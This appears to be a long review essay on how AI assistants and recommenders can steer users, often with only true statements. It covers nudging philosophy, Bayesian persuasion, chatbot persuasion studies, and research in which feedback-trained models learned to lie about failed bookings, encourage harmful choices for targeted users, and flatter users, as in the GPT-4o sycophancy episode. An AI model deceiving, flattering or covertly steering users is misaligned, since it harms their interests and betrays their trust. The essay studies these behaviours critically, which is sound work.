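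Gigerenzer makes a similar case about framings. In another experiment, people poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one, and then had to put the "half-empty" glass at the edge of the table. Most chose the glass that had started full. "Half-empty" and "half-full" are logically equivalent, but a listener can learn something about the past from which one a speaker chooses. In a set of experiments about surgery, 80% to 94% of participants chose to describe the surgery by its survival rate when they had learned that fewer patients survived without it. A patient who hears "90% survive" may therefore reasonably infer that the doctor thinks surgery improves the odds.

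The rival explanation is that people keep defaults out of laziness. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found substantial default effects even when changing the default took no effort, which supports Levy's view that people treat defaults as advice. But tired and distracted people are more susceptible to shortcuts of this kind. Levy answers that it makes sense to rely on advice when you can't think properly. He may be right, but then their greater susceptibility fits both explanations. A more informative test would tell people that someone had picked the default at random and see whether they still kept it.

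Levy defends nudging but accepts that a badly chosen default undermines autonomy, because it gives people a bad reason, much as a lie does. If readers take the top of a list as a recommendation, an operator who secretly sells the top place is giving them bad advice. By Levy's argument, an unlabelled paid ranking therefore fairly clearly undermines autonomy.

Douglas worries that such defences justify too much. He imagines prison staff who spray a thirst hormone into the cafeteria so that the inmates will drink more water. The inmates know about the spray but can't avoid it. Andreas Schmidt, another defender of nudges, counts a process as rational if it reliably serves a person's ends in their environment. Thirst is normally a reliable guide to what the body needs, so by this standard the spray neither harnesses irrationality nor subverts rationality. Douglas argues that the most plausible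 version of Levy's defence also covers some interventions of this sort. Few people would say that the spray treats inmates as rational agents. Anyone who agrees has to conclude that an influence can work through a sensible mental process without treating people as rational agents.

### Keeling's missing fact

Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, had already criticised Levy's first paper on different grounds. He argues that even if a nudge doesn't bypass reasoning, it may involve a kind of deceit that fails to respect the person. He imagines a choice between A and B in which only two facts matter. Someone who knew just one of them, whichever it was, would have overriding reason to choose A, but someone who knew both would have decisive reason to choose B. If I tell you only one, you choose A by reasoning well, and I have exploited your good reasoning.

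Keeling leaves the facts abstract, but suppose a town has two bridges, and you must either set off early by car or take the train. If you hear that one bridge is closed, you should leave early and use the other, but if you hear that both are closed, you should take the train. If both are closed and an assistant mentions only one closure, it tells you nothing false but leads you to drive when you should take the train.

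Keeling's other example is a law that makes a partisan newspaper print some arguments for the opposing side, so that its readers become more open to them. He thinks the law disrespects the readers because it assumes they couldn't have chosen their newspaper for good reasons.

Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, agrees that nudges can deceive but says that arguments can too, so deception is not a fault specific to nudges. He thinks the newspaper law deceives no one unless the government keeps it secret, and readers may skip the extra articles. If exposing people to unwanted information were disrespectful, arguing with them would be too.

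Levy is right that Keeling's cases don't show that nudging is more suspect than argument, which is what the objection was supposed to show. But the cases still raise a problem for users of a feed, who see a tiny fraction of the available posts and have little way of knowing whether the missing ones would have changed their minds. The newspaper case resembles a feed that mixes in posts from the other side. Levy's answer would allow this if the operator is open about it and users can scroll past those posts.

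### "Something has to come first"

Thaler and Sunstein's main defence, which doesn't depend on Levy's psychology, is that people will be influenced either way, so we may as well choose the influence that helps them. Somebody has to put something at eye level in the cafeteria, and a doctor who gives both figures still has to say one first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation responds with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway carriage so full that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will miss his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable plainly doesn't excuse Jones.

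The example refutes the claim that deliberate influence is fine whenever some influence is unavoidable. It doesn't show that nudging is wrong, since Jones also harms his rival for his own gain. Nobody would complain if he had used the crush to knock a stranger clear of a falling suitcase. Both cases depend on what Jones was trying to do and what happened as a result, not on whether some contact was inevitable. Similarly, the fact that some book has to come first in a list doesn't explain why a particular publisher's book is at the top.

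Koralus doubts that nudges are inevitable. A pension form can require people to choose, with evenly worded options and no default, though this takes them some time and involves a little compulsion. He adds that reliable framing effects are hard to find, and that at least one famous bias, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own, fades with trading experience. He cites a 2022 analysis that, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, found no evidence that nudges work. Sunstein counts even a sunny day or a full moon as choice architecture, which Koralus compares to calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. Choice architecture defined this widely is certainly inevitable, but that doesn't show that the kind somebody designs is inevitable too.

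Designers can also reduce influence they can't remove. Gigerenzer would have the doctor say both that 90% of patients survive and that 10% die. One number still comes first, but the order probably matters less than leaving one out. In a puzzle about a disease expected to kill 600 people, respondents choose differently depending on whether they read that a programme will save 200 people or that 400 will die. The effect disappeared when researchers stated both numbers.

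A feed's operator has to put some post first, but it need not be the one a model predicts will keep a particular user scrolling.

### When the nudge adapts to the person

Yeung calls nudges that software personalises and continually updates "hypernudges". She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which forces the driver to do anything. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and current traffic.

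A hypernudge uses data about a user's behaviour to change what that user sees next. The company can also store this data and use it for other purposes. By combining it with everyone else's, the company can find trends and use them to adjust each person's choices. Hypernudges can also reach more people than physical designs do. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a change to Facebook's feed can affect millions of people at once. When Yeung wrote, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300.

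Google Maps also shows that personalisation need not threaten autonomy. The driver chooses the destination, can tell whether the route worked, and would usually endorse the advice on reflection. Personalisation may also correct a weakness of ordinary nudges. Koralus describes research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks have only a small effect on people with poor self-control and a stronger one on people who don't have that problem and who dislike the labels. Sunstein has suggested that AI could instead tailor nudges to individuals.

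The operator of a feed, not the user, decides what the ranking is for. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, and that this creates its own danger, because designers can count on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

Personalisation also makes the usual conditions for acceptable nudges harder to meet. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* identifies three that are central to the debate: nudges should be easy to resist, transparent and compatible with rationality. Turning down one suggestion is easy, but a system that learns from the refusal can keep making better-aimed ones. Personalisation reduces transparency because people no longer see the same thing. Everyone in a cafeteria can look at the counter and complain about it together, but as Koralus points out, if I see a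 warning and you don't, we have no shared experience from which to criticise the policy. Levy's defence of nudges as compatible with rationality relies on people being right to treat a nudge as a recommendation. Users may read a personal ranking as "best for you" when the operator has ranked the posts by how likely each one is to keep them watching.

Yeung considers users' consent to these practices weak, though a company might cite it in its defence. Reading the privacy policies people accept would take an estimated 244 hours a year, according to one study, and companies often find uses for data that they hadn't thought of when they collected it. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between them, and it claimed that they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung argues that they could not reasonably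 have expected the experiment. She also thinks that consent to the use of one's data does not cover being deceived, which would need specific consent.

Honest notice might work better, but it could make nudges less effective. Yeung imagines a cafeteria sign explaining that the healthier dishes are at the front because customers find it hard to choose them. She expects the sign to weaken the nudge, and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that nudging techniques "work best in the dark". Such a sign would be a rough test of Levy's claim. If customers follow the arrangement because they take it as sound advice, an honest explanation shouldn't put many of them off, so if the effect collapses once they know about it, it probably wasn't working as advice.

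Personalising a nudge makes more depend on the operator's aims and makes those aims harder to check, but it doesn't make an acceptable nudge unacceptable. Yeung also calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but only measurements of what users do can establish whether they are.

### Asking questions instead

Koralus thinks people face a dilemma as life becomes more complicated. Without AI they may be unable to handle their decisions, and with it they may drift into what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes that assistants should support inquiry instead of nudging users, the way a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions but doesn't try to win the student over, and a tutorial can go well even if the two end up disagreeing.

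His standard for success is "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever relevant questions they went on to consider, even if they haven't considered them all. In his example, someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after thinking about health and delivery times. Then the app shows a large banner of what is most popular in the area, and the customer orders that instead because they worry about missing out. The banner may be accurate and well meant, but the customer would reject the new choice after a few minutes' thought about what they care about.

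Questions can also steer users. Koralus concedes that a sophist can look like a philosopher and that asking questions guarantees nothing, so he requires that the assistant itself aim at the truth and that users, not vendors, control how it works. Those conditions are hard to meet in a product that somebody has to pay for, and they leave open who decides which questions are relevant. Still, a question invites the user to choose an answer, including one the designer didn't want, while a pre-ticked box does not.

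People also use assistants to save effort, and Koralus allows for this. He wants to keep the burden on users small, and he says that people enjoying dinner with friends don't have to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. A quick recommendation of a novel, with honest reasons, would probably meet his standard, because most readers would stick with the book after a few more questions. An assistant's first suggestion for a mortgage is much less likely to meet it. Researchers could test this by asking borrowers those questions after they had chosen and seeing whether they changed their minds.

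## Can a system steer people using only true statements?

A system can steer people using only true statements, even when they know how it decides what to reveal and draw the right conclusions from what it reveals. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with a mathematical model.

The model has a sender, who decides what to reveal, and a receiver, who then acts. The sender first chooses a rule for which message to send in which circumstances, and must then follow it. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message and revises their beliefs by Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor must report every finding to the judge but can choose which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask an expert witness.

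### An honest assistant that sells too many books

The numbers in the prosecutor example also apply to a bookshop. Suppose 30% of the novels in an assistant's catalogue would suit a particular reader. Buying a novel that suits the reader is worth +1 to them, buying one that doesn't is worth -1, and buying nothing is worth 0, so the reader buys if the chance that a novel suits them is at least 0.5. The assistant can tell which novels suit the reader, and its operator earns the same from every sale.

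If the assistant reveals nothing, the reader faces a 30% chance each time and never buys. If it reveals everything, the reader buys the 30% that fit. But the operator can sell more by having the assistant recommend every good fit and 3/7 of the misfits. Out of 100 novels, it then recommends 30 that fit and 30 that don't, and the chance that a recommended novel fits is

$$P(\text{fit} \mid \text{recommended}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

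That is just enough to make the reader buy.

| What the assistant does | Novels bought, per 100 | Misfits among them | Reader's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| Recommends all good fits and 3/7 of misfits | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The operator sells twice as many novels as it would under full disclosure, and the reader does no better than with no assistant. If the assistant recommended only 1/7 of the misfits, a recommended novel would have a 75% chance of fitting, and the reader would buy 40 novels and come out 20 ahead. If it recommended half the misfits, the chance would drop to 46% and the reader would stop buying.

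Bayes's theorem requires only that the receiver's beliefs average out to the original probability. Here the reader assigns a 0.5 probability of being suited to each of the 60% of novels that the assistant recommends and 0 to each of the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Within that limit, the operator does best by making readers just confident enough to buy. If 60% of the catalogue suited the reader, they would buy without any advice, and the operator would sell most by revealing nothing. Whether a seller gains from informing customers therefore depends on what those customers would do without advice.

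Nothing in this example is false or hidden. The reader knows that "recommended" means "from a group in which half the novels will suit you", and decides correctly on that basis. If manipulation has to bypass reason or be hidden, the example doesn't count as manipulation. It probably does under Klenk's definition, because the operator chose the rule only for the sales it produces. The assistant is steering the reader whichever definition of manipulation is used.

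### A perfect forecasting record

Most readers don't know the rule an assistant uses to choose what to say, but they could check its record. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) studied a receiver who knows neither the sender's rule nor the true odds, but trusts the sender's forecasts as long as they stay calibrated.

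In one example, tomorrow's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as today's. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Another forecaster blurs these into forecasts of 60% and 40%. Over ten days, it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast, so the blurred forecasts also match how often it rains. But a farmer who covers the crops only when the chance of rain is above 70% would never cover them on the second forecaster's advice.

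Jain and Perchet prove that, if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, a well-informed sender who announces no rule can do as well in the long run as Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender. The bookshop assistant could put "50% chance you'll like this" on the novels it recommends and "0%" on the others. Those numbers would match the outcomes for years, and the assistant would still sell 30 misfits in every 100 novels. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the forecasts with what the assistant knew, as well as with what happened.

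### What the model leaves out

The sender has to stick to the rule, but the operator would earn more if the assistant also recommended the other 40 misfits. If readers expect it to recommend every misfit, they learn nothing from a recommendation and stop buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic in cases such as a school fixing its grading policy or researchers registering a drug trial in advance. Software that applies one rule to millions of requests also seems like a good candidate, though its operator can usually change the rule without telling anyone.

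Readers who don't know the rule may do worse than the model predicts. Someone who assumes every recommendation is a good fit would buy all 100 novels if the assistant recommended them all, and end up 40 worse off. Readers who reason correctly never do worse on average than they would without the assistant.

In the model, the operator also knows exactly how sure the reader has to be to buy. If the reader needed a 55% chance, the operator would sell nothing under the 3/7 rule. A cautious operator would leave some margin, and the reader would keep part of the benefit.

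### Order, wording and omission

An assistant that writes sentences can also slant true statements through emphasis and omission, as in the one-sided pitch for the sponsored novels.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested whether language models steer people using only true statements when they have a goal but no instruction to slant anything. They wrote 160 scenarios in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each of twelve model set-ups summarised the same six facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol.

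The models hardly ever dropped the unfavourable facts. The gap in coverage between favourable and unfavourable facts moved most in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only by about 3 percentage points. The models mainly changed order and wording. When given a goal, they put a favourable fact ahead of an unfavourable one 4 to 17 percentage points more often. Wording can also favour a goal without changing the facts. For example, "just $8,900" makes a cost sound small but keeps the number accurate. A judge model rated the wording of each fact as helping the goal (+1), neutral (0) or hurting it (-1), and the average rose by 0.15 to 0.30 in every set-up.

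The finding about omission may not carry over to real products. Six facts fit easily into a short summary, but a bookshop assistant has hundreds of facts about each novel and must leave most of them out. Giannouris and colleagues also measured what the models wrote, not what readers did afterwards. Since framing effects are unreliable, a slanted summary won't always change a decision.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses a proposal to cross-examine the model, for example by asking it whether users would change their minds after researching the topic for a day. This would expose the 3/7 rule, because a day's research would reverse half the purchases. It would also expose Keeling's missing fact, as long as the model answered honestly.

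### Steering by asking questions

An assistant often asks what the user is looking for before it recommends anything. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) worked out how much a platform could steer people through those questions alone. The three economists, from Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, built a theoretical model and did not test it on people.

In one model, each question divides the available items into groups. Users don't know the individual items but can tell how good each group is on average, and they choose the best group. The platform then divides that group, and so on until one item is left.

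Suppose four novels are worth 10, 6, 2 and 2 to a reader, and the platform earns most from the one worth 6. It offers that novel first and asks, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other three are worth 4.67 on average, so the reader takes the novel worth 6 and never finds the one worth 10. If the platform had offered the best novel first, the reader would have taken it. In both cases the platform only asks a question, so it states nothing false.

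Banchio and colleagues prove that users never end up with an item worth less than the average of the whole set, but a platform can still steer them to one worth far less than the best. For example, if one of ten novels is worth 9 to a reader, one is worth 1 and eight are worth nothing, the average is 1. The platform can sell the reader the novel worth 1 by offering it against "something else", which is also worth 1 on average, because the model assumes that users settle ties in the platform's favour. The reader has no reason to regret accepting, since the alternative looked no better.

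These examples assume that the platform knows what the user likes. If it doesn't, always proposing the most profitable item first can backfire, because a user who turns it down may end up with the least profitable one. To do as well as possible in the worst case, the platform should choose its first proposal partly at random. With *n* items, this guarantees at least 1/(*n* - 1) of what it could earn if it knew the user's tastes, or a ninth with ten items. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations would know far more than the platform in the model, so it could probably do much better than this minimum at steering the user.

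In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio draws a lesson about transparency from this result, arguing that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, like a waiter who always suggests the most expensive dish. But in the model, predictability lowers the platform's payoff. Users don't obviously lose anything when they become harder to steer, and an operator could disclose that it randomises.

Being able to leave protects users more. If users take what they see at face value and have no alternative, the platform earns most by showing only its most profitable item. If they might have a better option elsewhere, and the platform doesn't know how good it is, hiding items risks losing them, so the platform gives every item some chance of appearing. Real users can also ignore the question and ask for the full list, which the model doesn't allow.

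A platform's separate goal could be something other than profit, such as safety or exposing people to a wider range of views, both of which Banchio and colleagues mention. A user might endorse either one.

### Chatbots that argue with facts

The strongest evidence that factual content persuades people comes from two large studies of political persuasion published in journals in December 2025. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes.

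The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved it by 8.3 points, and moral appeals did worse than that. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average.

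Strategies and models that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. This is a correlation, and conversations with more claims may have differed in other ways.

In the other study, a more direct test, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots were far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

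Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but many weren't. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web access check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who disagreed by 26.5 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. In Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries, even though they were told to stay factual.

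The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

Both studies were experiments with willing participants, so neither shows how many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. Science Media Centre Spain also notes that Lin and colleagues did not measure actual votes.

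### When the conclusion is false

Arguing for a false conclusion should be harder when using only true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

When GPT-4o argued for a theory without instructions to be truthful, belief in it rose by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The number of checkable claims per conversation barely changed, but the share of false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The instruction made little difference to how well GPT-4o argued against the theories.

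Telling the truth therefore removed most of the effect, but not all. The remaining false claims may explain part of the remaining effect, so this result isn't a clean measure of the effect of true statements alone, though it is the closest any of these experiments comes to one.

This result is probably compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication didn't help, because an ordinary policy dispute has plenty of true facts on both sides, while few true facts support the claim that a government controls its citizens with aircraft trails. If so, a rule against false statements protects people best on questions with a factual answer. It would do much less for someone choosing a candidate, a mortgage or a novel.

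### Is this informing?

The political chatbots gave people relevant facts, most of them true, and let people weigh those facts themselves, which fits the definition of informing. They also selected the facts to support a side the researchers assigned, which is steering.

Random assignment makes the steering easy to see. A voter assigned the chatbot supporting Harris moved towards Harris, but would probably have moved the other way, or at least stayed put, with the chatbot supporting Trump. The candidates and their records were the same either way, so even if both chatbots had made only true statements, at least one would have given that voter an unfair selection.

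One-sided argument can be a good way to inform people. It works in court because the jury hears from both lawyers and knows whom each one represents. Akbulut and colleagues similarly say that rational persuasion needs transparent goals as well as good evidence. A chatbot that states its side and makes only true claims would meet that standard. It would fail if it hid its side, even if every claim were true, or if nearly a third of its claims were false. Participants in both studies knew they were talking to an AI, but people who ask their usual assistant about a policy probably don't expect it to argue for one side, and may never hear from the other.

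The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens with different views discusses a set of proposals, and the organisers measure opinions before and after. An assistant would pass if it moved users roughly as the poll would. Someone still has to run the poll and choose what participants read, which is impractical for everyday choices such as picking one of ten novels. For political questions, though, the comparison can judge whether an effect is legitimate separately from how large it is. A ten-point shift could pass if the discussion also moved people ten points, while a two-point shift in the opposite direction from the poll's would fail.

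## Why would a system steer its users if nobody told it to?

Operators can instruct a system to steer. Salvi and colleagues told their shopping assistants to promote sponsored books, and the political chatbots argued for the side the researchers assigned. In those cases somebody chose the direction, and an investigator could find that choice in a prompt or a ranking rule.

Other steering results from training. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a shop whose recommender shifts customers' preferences to maximise sales, at the customers' expense, although nobody at the shop intended it.

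Steering that an operator requests can occur together with steering that nobody requested. In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), an operator temporarily boosted certain videos, and engagement stayed higher after the boost ended. The recommender had most likely learned from people's responses during the boost and kept applying what it learned, which made a lasting change to the feed that the operator hadn't asked for.

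### Why changing the user can pay

Recommenders learn to raise whatever metric their operator measures. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube changed its main target around 2011–2012 from click-through rate to watch time and session length. One explanation is that clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, while watch time better indicated that people found a video worth finishing. But a system can increase both clicks and watch time either by finding what people already like or by changing what they like.

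A small example shows how the second can happen. Suppose a feed shows a user two items in a row, choosing A or B each time. The user clicks A with probability 0.5. They click B with probability 0.4 at first, but seeing B once raises that to 0.8.

| Shown first | Shown second | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| B | A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

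A system that maximises the next click shows A both times, while one that maximises total clicks over the two steps shows B both times. B is less likely to get the first click, but showing it first makes the second click much more likely. The user started out preferring A and now prefers B, although the second system was told only to maximise total clicks.

A system that plans further ahead can gain from weaker effects on its users. Suppose seeing B once raised the probability of a click on it from 0.4 to only 0.55. Over two steps, showing B would bring an expected 0.95 clicks, against 1.0 for A. Over four steps, B would bring 0.4 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.05 clicks, against 2.0 for A.

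A system that looks only one click ahead can still steer its users. If it happens to show B once, perhaps while trying out new items, B's probability rises to 0.8 and the system will show B from then on.

The arithmetic is the same whether B is opera or online gambling. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people often consent to having their tastes changed, and proposes that recommenders learn users' "meta-preferences", the preferences they want to have. Somebody who wants to like opera might be grateful for the second B.

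### Four axes and a diagram

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked at how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They found that definitions of manipulation depend on four things, which they call axes:

- **Incentives:** whether changing a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences increases the reward the system receives in training.
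- **Intent:** whether the system's behaviour comes from something like planning how to reach an objective.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Researchers test for an incentive with a causal diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world (including the user's state), and the reward. Arrows run from causes to effects. If a path leads from a decision through the user's state to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that state. In the two-step example, showing B changes the user's taste, which changes the second click, which counts towards the reward. If only the first click counted, there would be no such path, because the taste changes after that click. *User Tampering in Reinforcement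 Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses a diagram of this kind to show that recommenders have an incentive to influence users' preferences when they use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can maximise reward over many steps.

A system with an incentive may not act on it, since with too little data it may never learn that showing B increases its reward. An incentive also isn't necessarily bad. A maths tutor that chooses the order of exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and needs one to be useful.

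Designers can remove the incentive to influence users, for instance by penalising influence heavily. They can also hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on the user. Users may still change, but the system doesn't plan to change them. Carroll and colleagues also warn that repeated retraining and adjustment can favour long-term manipulation, even if each version of the system optimises only for the next click, because engineers may keep the versions that earn the most.

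The other axes give less definite answers. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, but open guilt trips are a problem for this view, as they are for the hidden-influence account. Judging harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes are harmful. For the feed that shows B twice, the incentive is clear from the diagram, covertness depends on what the user knows about the ranking, and harm depends on what B is.

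### Can software intend anything?

Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition applies whether or not the system has a mind.

Researchers can look for intent in this sense by changing how the system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose engineers retrained the two-step feed on users whose interest in B never grows. The feed would switch to A if it had been showing B for its effect on users' taste, but would keep showing B if the cause was a programming fault. However, researchers have no agreed standard for how much adaptation amounts to planning, and plans are hard to find by inspecting a language model's internals. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system trying actions at random could count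 as a manipulator after one unlucky output.

Some accounts of manipulation, such as Klenk's, require an aim, so some people will object that software without aims can't manipulate anyone. Calling what training produces "intent" could also let a company blame its product.

One can accept all of this and still hold somebody responsible. Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent doesn't absolve its designers, who remain responsible for its safety however unpredictable it becomes. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues from what companies could foresee. Before Meta launched chatbots with celebrities' faces in 2023, it reportedly spent thousands of hours testing them with difficult prompts, and other companies' chatbots had already failed in public. Krook concludes that the major companies know the problems with such products and can readily foresee them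 in a new launch.

The objection may therefore be right about the word "manipulate," but the people who chose the reward, and those who kept the system running after seeing what it did, should still answer for the effects. How much they could have foreseen depends on what was known at the time, and researchers have learned a good deal since 2022.

### Simulated users, 2022 to 2024

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares several recommenders on the same group of simulated users, whose preferences could shift in response to what they saw. The recommender trained by reinforcement learning made the users' preferences converge on a single point. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree.

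The researchers compared these changes with how the users would have drifted if they had seen random items. By that measure, the reinforcement learning system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for pulling users away from their natural drift. The penalised system still produced engagement. Because the researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change, the simulation shows that training will exploit such changes if they exist, but not how far real tastes move. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops a similar idea into a cap on how far a system may move someone's preferences from a reference path over a given period.

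Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent for assistants in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.

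The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and kept giving the others appropriate advice. Anyone who checked a random sample of its conversations would probably have thought the model was fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes backfired. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

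Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often described deceiving users for their own benefit. Although this looks like intent, the researchers were cautious about calling it that because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. They chose settings where they expected trouble, and none of the ratings came from real people. They argue that a model can learn in training to find real users with similar habits even if there are only a few.

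### Real users, 2025 and 2026

Meta has since tested this kind of training on the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can give the Meta AI chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

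| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. None of this is sinister, and the 28% rise means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. But nobody at Meta wanted a chatbot that tried to end conversations. Training led it to an easy way of getting hearts, much as Williams and colleagues would have predicted, though with far milder results.

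In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

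Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Those trials also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so the company was checking the model with the same kind of evidence that had helped distort it. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly.

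In other products, engagement is the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, including one that raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%.

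The eighth version scored too high on the reward model, which rated its replies higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Real engagement fell by 2.9% on the depth measure. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. That rule helps Meta catch a chatbot that scores well without increasing engagement, but it doesn't protect users from one that really does keep them talking longer than they would like.

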